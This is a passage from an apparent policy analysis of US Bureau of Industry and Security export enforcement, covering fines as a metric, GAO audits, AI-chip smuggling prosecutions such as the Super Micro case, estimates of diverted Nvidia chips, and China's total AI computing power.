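Lutnick's range seems to be based on a longer-term average. In the same budget request, BIS wrote that each special agent had generated over $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. The nearly $152 million it requested for new agents and support specialists in fiscal 2027 comes to about $485,000 per post, so $3.3 million would be almost seven times the cost. But that average includes the very large ZTE settlements and the Seagate fine. In fiscal 2024, BIS's roughly 150 agents generated less than $200,000 each, or about 40 percent of the cost of a new post, even counting forfeitures and restitution.

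An average also doesn't show much about how much one more agent would add in penalties. To bring in three times their cost, the new staff would have to add about $456 million a year, well over the $324 million total for 2025. Ten times their cost would be $1.5 billion a year, more than ZTE agreed to pay in 2018. BIS expects that with many more agents "large penalties will become more frequent", and it may be right, since it has leads that nobody is following. But a large penalty requires a large violation by a large company, and more agents can only find such cases sooner, not increase the number that exist.

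The revenue claim also conflicts with Peters's argument that higher penalties would deter violations. Fines may rise for a few years while BIS works through old cases, but the agency can't promise Congress that revenue and compliance will both keep growing.

BIS doesn't keep the money from fines. Federal agencies generally have to send money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress provides otherwise, and the appropriation language in the 2026 budget request lets BIS retain payments for materials and services but does not mention penalties. Criminal fines mostly go into a federal fund for crime victims, and forfeitures usually go into funds that the Justice and Treasury Departments spend on law enforcement. BIS therefore has a weaker incentive to seek large fines than a police force has to seize cars it can keep. A large fine helps BIS only indirectly, when its leaders use it to argue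 for a bigger budget.

Export controls work best when they prevent the forbidden sale, which leaves nothing to fine. Fines are therefore a poorer measure of an export control agency than revenue is of a tax office, whose job is to raise it. If Bosch had stopped selling to Huawei when its packaging contractor raised the issue in September 2020, Huawei would have gone without most of the $72 million of sensors and software, and the 2026 penalty total would have been about $36 million lower.

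Seizures, which stop goods, unlike fines, fell as fines rose. BIS reported more than 2,600 seizures in fiscal 2024 and, according to Mondaq, 232 in fiscal 2025, while detentions stayed at about 700. The drop of over 90 percent is so steep that BIS may have changed how it counts seizures. If it didn't, BIS did much worse at intercepting shipments in the year of record penalties.

### What the auditors found

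GAO told Congress in 2007 that the State and Commerce Departments had not assessed how effective their export controls were. In a 2012 report, GAO looked at how the agencies that investigate export violations measured their own work. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement counted arrests, indictments, convictions and "the total dollar fines", among other things. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) mainly tracked the share of closed investigations that led to an arrest, indictment, conviction or seizure.

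GAO accepted that such counts show how much work an agency is doing, but objected that "measuring arrests does not indicate success at impeding criminal operations", or show whether the weaknesses that smugglers exploit have shrunk. Export investigations took two to three years on average and produced few arrests compared with other police work. An agent who has to meet a numerical standard therefore does better with several small cases than with a single difficult one, and GAO warned that the counts "may encourage agents to pursue less significant investigations". It also found that the total number of goods moving illegally through third countries was unknown, and that enforcement and intelligence agencies had no formal process for estimating trends.

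GAO asked Commerce and the Department of Homeland Security to make sure their new measures tracked progress in preventing or deterring illegal exports. It also asked the enforcement agencies to develop common measures of effectiveness and to work with the intelligence agencies on measuring illegal transshipment. GAO later closed Commerce's part of the first recommendation as implemented, after BIS showed it budget submissions that contained performance metrics. The intelligence unit that was supposed to provide data for the second had a white paper but no staff, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented in November 2019, when Homeland Security said it would take no further action.

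The metrics that satisfied GAO do not measure diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) has twelve performance indicators, including these four:

| Indicator | 2022 result | 2023 result | 2023 target | 2025 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that deter or prevent a violation, plus cases that lead to charges | 1,864 | 1,846 | 1,600 | 1,840 |
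| End-use checks | 1,151 | 1,509 | 830 | 1,275 |
| Exporters trained | 28,270 | 28,113 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Export filings that comply with the EAR | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

To BIS's credit, none of the twelve indicators in the table is a target for fines. The first, its main enforcement target, fell by only 1 percent between 2022 and 2023, while penalties rose 26-fold because of the Seagate case.

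That indicator, however, counts a prosecution that took years and an action that prevented a single shipment as one each. The Department of Commerce had earlier reworded it from "investigative actions" that prevent a violation to "actions" that deter or prevent one, which lets more kinds of work qualify. The 2023 target for end-use checks was lower than the number BIS had completed in any of the previous four years, including the worst of the pandemic, so BIS could hardly miss it. A smuggler who declares AI servers as ordinary computers may well file paperwork that looks compliant, so even the compliance rate for export filings, which sounds closest to an outcome, can miss smuggling.

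The 2026 request is much shorter, and its table of contents includes no performance plan. The first enforcement accomplishment it lists is the figure of $3.3 million per agent.

### A parallel from securities regulation

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has had a similar problem with counting. For years it announced record numbers of enforcement actions. In *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016), the law professor Urska Velikonja separated cases about new misconduct from follow-on proceedings, in which the SEC bars someone from the industry after a court has ruled against them. She found that the SEC could count the same misconduct two or three times, and that much of the apparent growth disappeared once she removed the repeats.

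The SEC published a similar breakdown for fiscal 2015. Of the 807 actions it reported that year, 507 were independent cases. The other 300, or 37 percent, were follow-on proceedings or actions against companies that had failed to file required reports.

The same sorting would cut BIS's numbers more. In fiscal 2025, 55 percent of its administrative actions were denial orders against people whom courts had already convicted. These orders are useful, as are SEC bars that keep fraudsters from selling shares. But they add little information about how many violations BIS found, because the same exporter may be counted in both the convictions and the administrative actions.

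### Which cases bring in money

Suppose BIS chose cases only for the penalties they yield. It would rank them by expected money per year of an agent's time:

r = q × C / t

Here q is the chance that the case ends in a penalty, C is the amount the government can collect, and t is the number of agent-years the case takes. The table applies this to two invented cases, each involving $40 million of illegal exports a year.

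| | Company that confesses | Smuggling ring |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-years needed | 1 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 95% | 50% |
| Money the government can collect | $20 million | $1 million |
| Expected money per agent-year | $19 million | $83,000 |
| Exports that success would stop over the next year | none | $40 million |
| Expected exports stopped per agent-year | none | $3.3 million |

The confession brings in more than 200 times as much revenue for each hour of an agent's time as the smuggling case, but it stops no exports, because the company has already stopped. The numbers are made up, but they reflect real differences between the cases. A company that confesses pays its own lawyers to reconstruct the shipments, and it has assets and a reason to settle. A smuggling ring has shell companies in several countries, witnesses whom American agents can't compel to testify, and little money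 that the agency can collect. The example leaves out deterrence, which could favour either case, depending on who hears about it.

BIS's recent record only partly fits this incentive. Bosch and Exyte both disclosed their own violations, and both paid. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that the year's first big settlements concerned flawed legal interpretations and failures of compliance procedure as well as obvious diversion. But the largest fine, on Applied Materials, was the legal maximum and therefore included no discount for disclosure. BIS agents also helped build the Super Micro case, which may bring in nothing for years, and Kessler listed it beside the fines. The stalled Nvidia investigations that CBS News reported would also fit the incentive, but the insiders who described them blamed Lutnick and his deputies for getting in the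 way. Nobody outside the agency can tell how much the search for revenue has affected BIS's choices.

BIS could settle much of this by publishing how its agents divide their time between self-disclosed cases, other corporate cases and smuggling networks. It could do so more easily than its partner agencies, since GAO found in 2012 that BIS's Office of Export Enforcement was the only one of the enforcement agencies whose staff worked exclusively on export controls.

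### Whether corporate fines reach the main sellers

Defenders of corporate cases can reply that a fine may turn the smugglers' suppliers into what Nagin calls sentinels. Since a few companies make most of the controlled advanced chips and servers, one case against a large manufacturer might do more to stop smuggling than six agent-years spent on a single ring. On this view, the confession in the table has value because other companies read about it.

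There is some evidence that enforcement has this effect. In June 2023, two months after the Seagate fine, a trade lawyer named Enslen said more companies were auditing their compliance programmes, holding tailored training and examining their whole supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Reviewing Compliance Programs Amid Rise in Enforcement Scrutiny, Lawyer Says* (2023). But he was describing the companies he saw. Three agencies had also just issued joint guidance on compliance, and Enslen noticed a "deliberate uptick" in outreach by BIS's enforcement office. The fine, the guidance or the outreach could have prompted the audits.

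The clearest example in Kessler's July testimony of companies changing their conduct involved no fine. Another part of BIS administers the Connected Vehicles Rule, which keeps software and hardware from foreign adversaries out of American cars. After discussions with BIS, several carmakers decided to remove such technology from the vehicles they sell in the United States. The rule covers domestic sales, so the example applies only partly to smuggling, but it shows that BIS can find out whether companies have changed their plans and tell Congress. Kessler gave no comparable example for chip exporters.

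### Staff and outreach

BIS could make a strong case for more staff without mentioning revenue. Its enforcement unit grew from 171 funded posts in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, while the rules on Russia and China multiplied and BIS took over export controls on many firearms. Kessler put the number at 299 for fiscal 2026 and asked for 669. He also said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which would mean far more than 669 posts.

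The 370 new posts would consist of the 290 agents, the 23 support specialists and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, based on combined figures from Roll Call and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The number of enforcement officers stationed abroad, which was 12 in mid-2025, would rise from 25 to 65. BIS also wants 38 engineers, outside the enforcement unit, to determine whether suspect goods needed a licence and to testify in court.

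In the 2026 request, BIS wrote that its field agents handled 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security. It asked for 193 more agents to reduce caseloads to that level. That would be roughly enough for the existing cases, since 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases, or about 10 each if divided among 343 agents. But BIS also listed another 19 leads per agent in the same document. If the new agents turned all of those leads into cases, each agent would have about 18. Congress then gave the unit $122 million for 2026, about a third of the increase BIS had asked for.

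BIS presented even this workload partly as lost income, writing that it "reduces the total amount of penalties imposed and fines collected". A better argument would start from an estimate of how many cases the agency ought to pursue and how long each takes. BIS last made such a long-term assessment in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. GAO recommended a new workforce plan in June 2025, and Commerce agreed. If every agent really brought in several times his salary, any number of agents would be worth hiring and no such plan would be necessary, which may be part of the claim's appeal.

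No one pushes for outreach to exporters in the same way. BIS trained more than 64,000 exporters in fiscal 2021 and about 28,000 in fiscal 2023. The slowdown that CSIS and Powers describe came later, while fines were rising. According to Mondaq, BIS did not mention better guidance for businesses or the licence backlog in its public statements on the 2027 request, and it reportedly told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants.

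Less guidance probably means more honest mistakes like the one at Bosch, some of which will become fines years later. Training can catch such errors, but BIS gets no visible credit when that happens. There is no sign that BIS cut outreach to have more companies to fine, and a staff shortage is a more likely explanation. But an agency that asks Congress to judge it by enforcement looks no worse when it lets training lapse. Peters did tell the subcommittee in February that more money would allow "more outreach to the business community".

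## How many AI chips are diverted and how many are caught

The penalty totals include no large case about finished AI chips because the government has mostly pursued chip smugglers in criminal court. Evidence on diversion therefore comes from criminal charges and from researchers' estimates of how many diverted chips prosecutors have not found.

### The chip cases in court

In the main American cases, someone generally is alleged to have ordered Nvidia chips or servers for a customer in a country where exports needed no licence, usually in Southeast Asia, and the hardware then went on to China.

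The largest case became public on March 19, 2026. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors did not give a total for the servers that reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

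Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The four counts cover conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw or show that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

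The table lists the main American cases, with the latest step known in each.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Period | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China | 2024–2025 | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw's trial is due in March 2027 |
| Earthmade, California | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | 2023–2024 | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
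| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | October 2024 – May 2025 | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 chips exported, two more shipments stopped | September 2023 – November 2025 | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars' worth of chips sought for China | Not given | Charged in March 2026 |

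Peters cited the Texas and Florida cases to show that his unit "punches well above its weight". In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News.

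The Florida case is much smaller. Four people allegedly exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, through a company called Janford Realtor. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). If each supercomputer held eight chips, as AI servers typically do, the stopped shipments had about as much computing power as the 400 A100s.

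The newest of the five cases, and the second largest, involves Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. He allegedly told manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order covered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip at eight chips per server. In the Zheng case, the defendants allegedly tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*.

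*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, a California court sentenced a man to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases, which will not add to American penalty totals. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth $390 million.

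### Why the record year contains no large chip case

The alleged Super Micro shipments took place in 2024 and 2025, but the case won't count toward any year's penalty total until a court orders someone to pay. If Sun is sentenced on schedule, anything he owes will count toward fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. A month's delay would push it into fiscal 2028.

Hsu pleaded guilty ten days after fiscal 2025 ended, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026. Hao Global can be fined up to twice its gross gain from the offence. Together, the Super Micro, Earthmade and Hao Global cases involve about $3 billion of hardware, nine times the penalty total for 2025. None of the three had led to a fine by the end of that year.

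In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) tally of indictments, a case about 400 old chips counts the same as one about billions of dollars' worth of servers. The Super Micro indictment also came too late for the 2025 count, and BIS lists it among the successes "continuing in 2026".

BIS's most useful action in the Super Micro case may have been its hold on the company's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer, and that hold may not appear in either count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that BIS imposed it long before the indictment became public. If the hold stopped further deliveries, it kept servers out of China before the case had added anything to the penalty total.

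End-use checks have a similar weakness. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for Super Micro's own auditors in August 2025, and that Sun helped prepare some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. BIS reports how many checks it completes, so a visit to a warehouse of replicas would count the same as one that found every server in place.

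### The first estimates

The best-known early estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central figure of about 140,000.

The researchers modelled two ways chips could reach China. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, companies posing as cloud providers place large orders with server makers and send on part of what they receive. The researchers broke each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sells in a year, and gave every factor a range based on press reports. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew thousands of random values from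 those ranges, and used the spread of the results as their estimate.

They also looked for smuggled chips on sale and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single chips on three Chinese websites. Among sellers who gave their stock, server sellers averaged about 1,200 chips and single-chip sellers about 400. Applying these averages to all the listings gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, which they round to 100,000.

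That number is uncertain. Only one of the three sites had sellers who stated how much stock they held, and not all of them did, so the calculation assumes that all the other sellers hold as much. CNAS also warns that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and that the largest deals would never appear on a public website. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

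The model depends heavily on what journalists find. In October 2023 the same researchers forecast an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later central estimate is eleven times that number. Smuggling may well have grown faster than they expected, but the main new information was a series of newspaper investigations, and an estimate built on such reports will tend to rise when reporters look harder.

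### Newer estimates

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more detailed estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one H100. Epoch AI used this unit because smugglers who switch to newer chips can deliver more computing power with fewer chips.

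Epoch reached that figure in two ways and blended the results. It first collected public allegations about diverted or missing chips, from indictments and the press, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled them up for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

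Epoch's central values are 80 percent for accuracy and about 25 percent for detection. In the two largest cases, it assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not account for at Megaspeed's sites. Using the midpoint for both leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying that by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch's simulation gives a median of 530,000.

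This method is skewed in the same way as BIS's fines. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89 percent of the computing power allegedly diverted, and no prosecutor has charged Megaspeed.

The assumed detection rate matters even more. Epoch based it on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable, but no evidence about chips confirms the number. Epoch's range is also wide, and its upper end is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote.

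Epoch's other method starts from the market inside China, where selling banned chips is not illegal:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips sold through such sellers

For 2024, Epoch assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each moved 204 to 12,000 chips a year and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through them. The middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, which gives roughly 143,000 chips after adding those smuggled through other channels. This is close to the CNAS figure because Epoch took most of these assumptions from CNAS. The top of the range for chips per seller is almost 60 times the bottom, which explains much of the uncertainty. Extended through 2025, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

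*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extends the CNAS estimate for 2024 into 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch's conversions.

| Estimate | Period | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 13,000 | 103,000 | 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 64,000 | 159,000 | 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 176,000 | 312,000 | 565,000 |
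| Epoch AI | 2025 | 189,000 | 480,000 | 1,289,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | Through 2025 | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 294,000 | 663,000 | 1,593,000 |

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS and Epoch used the CNAS method for half of its work. An error in the number of chips per seller would affect all three.

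Epoch's central estimate of chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, while BIS's penalty total rose twentyfold. If the estimate is right, rising fines evidently did not prevent a large increase in smuggling. This does not show that the fines failed, because they were imposed on other companies for other goods, and the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers. The estimate's ranges for the two years also overlap, so the increase is uncertain.

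### Evidence that does not depend on a seller count

Customs records offer a way to check these models. Both governments normally record goods shipped between their countries, so a large gap between the two records can be a sign of smuggling. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The summary in its *Geopolitics of AI* calls the pattern "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

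The $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 90,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade case, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price that Epoch's figures imply for the newer mix of chips in the Super Micro case. Both amounts are well below 660,000, which is consistent with Malaysia being only one route. But part of the gap may not be smuggled AI chips, since two customs services may value or classify the same shipment differently, and not every server contains an AI chip. The method also misses anything that smugglers hid from Chinese customs.

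Searches of procurement and trade records find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or China. At $35,000 per chip, those shipments would amount to fewer than 400 chips.

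C4ADS says that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Its count is therefore a very low minimum. The findings are more useful for identifying the kinds of institution that buy smuggled chips. C4ADS found that most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

Journalists have found larger amounts. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had been sold in China in three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly reached China in the same months, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

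Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, according to Quartz. These plans are evidence of demand, but they do not show that the chips arrived.

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being diverted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Kessler publicly contradicted him. Nvidia has since changed its emphasis. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that after Lui's arrest, the company called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

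### The DeepSeek allegation

In February 2026 Reuters reported, citing a senior Trump administration official, that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not sell to China. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The location matters because renting Blackwells in Malaysia would probably have been legal at the time, while Blackwells inside China would mean that someone had exported them illegally or diverted them on the way.

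The allegation is plausible. The Super Micro indictment covers the B200, a Blackwell chip, and the Financial Times found it widely available on the Chinese black market. DeepSeek also had a motive. According to CNAS, DeepSeek developed its earlier V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023, and its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

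But one unnamed official is thin evidence, and the US government has not published anything that would let outsiders check the claim. If true, it would show that smuggled chips had reached one of the main companies the controls target, but it would not help much in estimating how many chips smugglers have moved, because a developer's total number of chips cannot be inferred from a single model.

### A rough detection rate

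Estimates of the total make it possible to attempt a detection rate for chips:

detection rate = chips in charged cases ÷ chips smuggled

The first step is to count the chips in American criminal cases. The low count below includes only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, while the high count includes all $2.5 billion. The Earthmade figure assumes that all $300 million was spent on H100s at $35,000 each. The other figures come from Epoch, whose list includes ALX Solutions, another Californian case.

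| Case | Low count, H100-equivalents | High count, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 28,800 | 141,000 |
| Earthmade | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | 126 |
| Total | about 41,000 | about 153,000 |

Dividing these totals by Epoch's estimates of smuggling through 2025 gives the following rates.

| Estimate of chips smuggled | Rate with low count | Rate with high count |
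|---|---|---|
| Both methods, low (290,000) | 14% | 53% |
| Both methods, central (660,000) | 6% | 23% |
| Both methods, high (1.6 million) | 3% | 10% |
| Chinese market only, low (230,000) | 18% | 67% |
| Chinese market only, central (700,000) | 6% | 22% |
| Chinese market only, high (2.3 million) | 2% | 7% |

Under the central estimates, prosecutors have brought charges over roughly 6 to 25 percent of the smuggled computing power. The full range, 2 to 67 percent, is too wide to show whether enforcement is strong or weak.

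The rows for both methods are also partly circular. Epoch got half of its estimate by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes known, so dividing known cases by that estimate will tend to give about a quarter. The rows based only on the Chinese market mostly avoid this problem, though a few of the same brokers appear in both of Epoch's data sets.

A rate like this can jump without any change in smuggling. At the end of 2025, before the Super Micro and Earthmade indictments, the rate would have been about 3,500 chips out of 660,000, or half a percent. On the high count, the Super Micro indictment alone raised it to 22 percent. If prosecutors charged Megaspeed over all the chips that Epoch lists as missing, the rate would reach 40 percent. BIS could not have used the rate in 2025 to tell whether its enforcement was improving, because the investigations that would later change the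 rate were still secret.

The years don't match exactly either. Earthmade's alleged exports began in 2023, before the period Epoch covers, and prosecutors have not published a yearly breakdown of the Super Micro purchases. As with fines grouped by the date of the violation, later cases will probably raise the figure for 2025.

The courts have not tested most of the count of chips caught, either. Hao Global's 1,776 chips, a figure Epoch takes from the plea deal, are about 0.3 percent of the central estimate. Adding the $510 million of servers in the case where Sun has pleaded guilty would raise the share to nearly 5 percent, but one broker's guilty plea does not establish how many servers reached China.

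The 23 percent rate is also a share of chips, not of smugglers. One very large alleged scheme accounts for most of it, and the dozens of sellers in Epoch's model are in China, out of reach of American prosecutors. A small broker who moves 200 chips a year could therefore correctly believe that his own chance of getting caught is close to zero.

The rate counts cases in which the authorities caught someone, usually after the chips had arrived. They stopped far fewer chips. The more than $50 million seized in the Texas case would amount to about 1,400 chips if it were all H100s and no cash. The stopped Florida shipments add roughly 130. Together these make up about 0.2 percent of Epoch's central estimate and about 0.5 percent of its low one.

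Other seizures may have stopped more, but BIS did not say how many of its seizures and detentions involved AI chips.

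## How much computing power China has and whether controls slow its AI

Smugglers supply only part of the computing power that Chinese AI developers use. Developers also run chips that Chinese companies bought legally, chips designed by Huawei and other domestic firms, and chips that they rent in foreign data centres. The controls exist to limit the total, which has five entries:

usable computing power = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + chips rented abroad − retired chips

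In April 2026, ChinaTalk tried to count all of them except retirements. The table uses its figures but replaces its smuggling estimate of 452,000 with Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling through 2025. Figures are again in H100-equivalents.

| Entry | Central estimate | 90 percent range | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips, nearly half of the total from H20s |
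| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | H100s, H200s and the newer B200s |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei about 700,000, nine smaller makers the rest |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Mostly data centres in Southeast Asia |
| Retired chips | no estimate | – | – |

The four estimates add up to about 3.05 million. ChinaTalk's own total was 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world's supply, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The range is this wide mostly because of the smuggled and rented chips. The high estimate for legal imports is 1.4 times the low one, but for smuggled chips it is more than five times the low one. Smuggled chips, which enforcement affects most directly, are therefore the least certain part of the total.

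Every chip in the first row was legal when its maker sold it. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, the slightly weakened A800 and H800 until October 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. Enforcement cannot remove these chips, though they will eventually wear out. The A100s and A800s, the oldest Nvidia chips in the count, amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so retiring all of them would lower the total by less than 4 percent.

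The first of two rough checks on these numbers starts from the work the chips do. In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino estimated that running chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously. He divided that by 55 percent to allow for idle chips, added 128,000 for training, and assumed that 20 percent of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment. The result was 2.8 million, the same as the count of chips, but it depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million and at 30 percent 1.9 million, and Corvino considers both plausible. The calculation also seems to allow for idle inference chips twice.

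The second check is an official figure from China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million or 800,000 H100s, depending on which precision the agency used. The higher number would be close to the table's 2 million for chips inside China.

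The total had grown to 4.6 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported by ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 to the table, and raising the count of rented chips to the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk now finds in large clusters, brings the table nearly up to date and gives 4.1 million. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring that to 4.6 million. The sum matches IFP's estimate partly by luck, because it leaves out this year's output from Huawei's domestic rivals and includes Huawei chips that nobody has installed yet.

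ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* implies a higher total. In its November model, rented chips make up a fifth of China's computing power. If the large rented clusters alone come to 1.2 million, China's total must be at least 6 million.

### Licensed chips waiting in Hong Kong

US licences for the H200 have so far added little to the first row. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler called exports to date "minimal" in July 2026, although BIS had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips.

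The obstacle was the Chinese government, whose National Development and Reform Commission decides on each purchase and approved almost none for months. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each delivery was roughly 2.5 percent of the more than 400,000 that the two companies and Alibaba together had approval to buy in January. Regulators told buyers to keep most of the rest off the mainland, largely in Hong Kong, but the city doesn't have the capacity to run them. Nvidia was reportedly holding 500,000 H200s for Chinese customers, which would need about 625 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts.

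By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, then said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. At $35,000 each, the price in the Earthmade case, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 70,000 chips, so most of the chips in Hong Kong are probably still unsold.

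Those 600,000 chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. The Chinese government could bring them into use with one decision, without anyone breaking an American rule. Larger sales would matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

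### What Huawei can make

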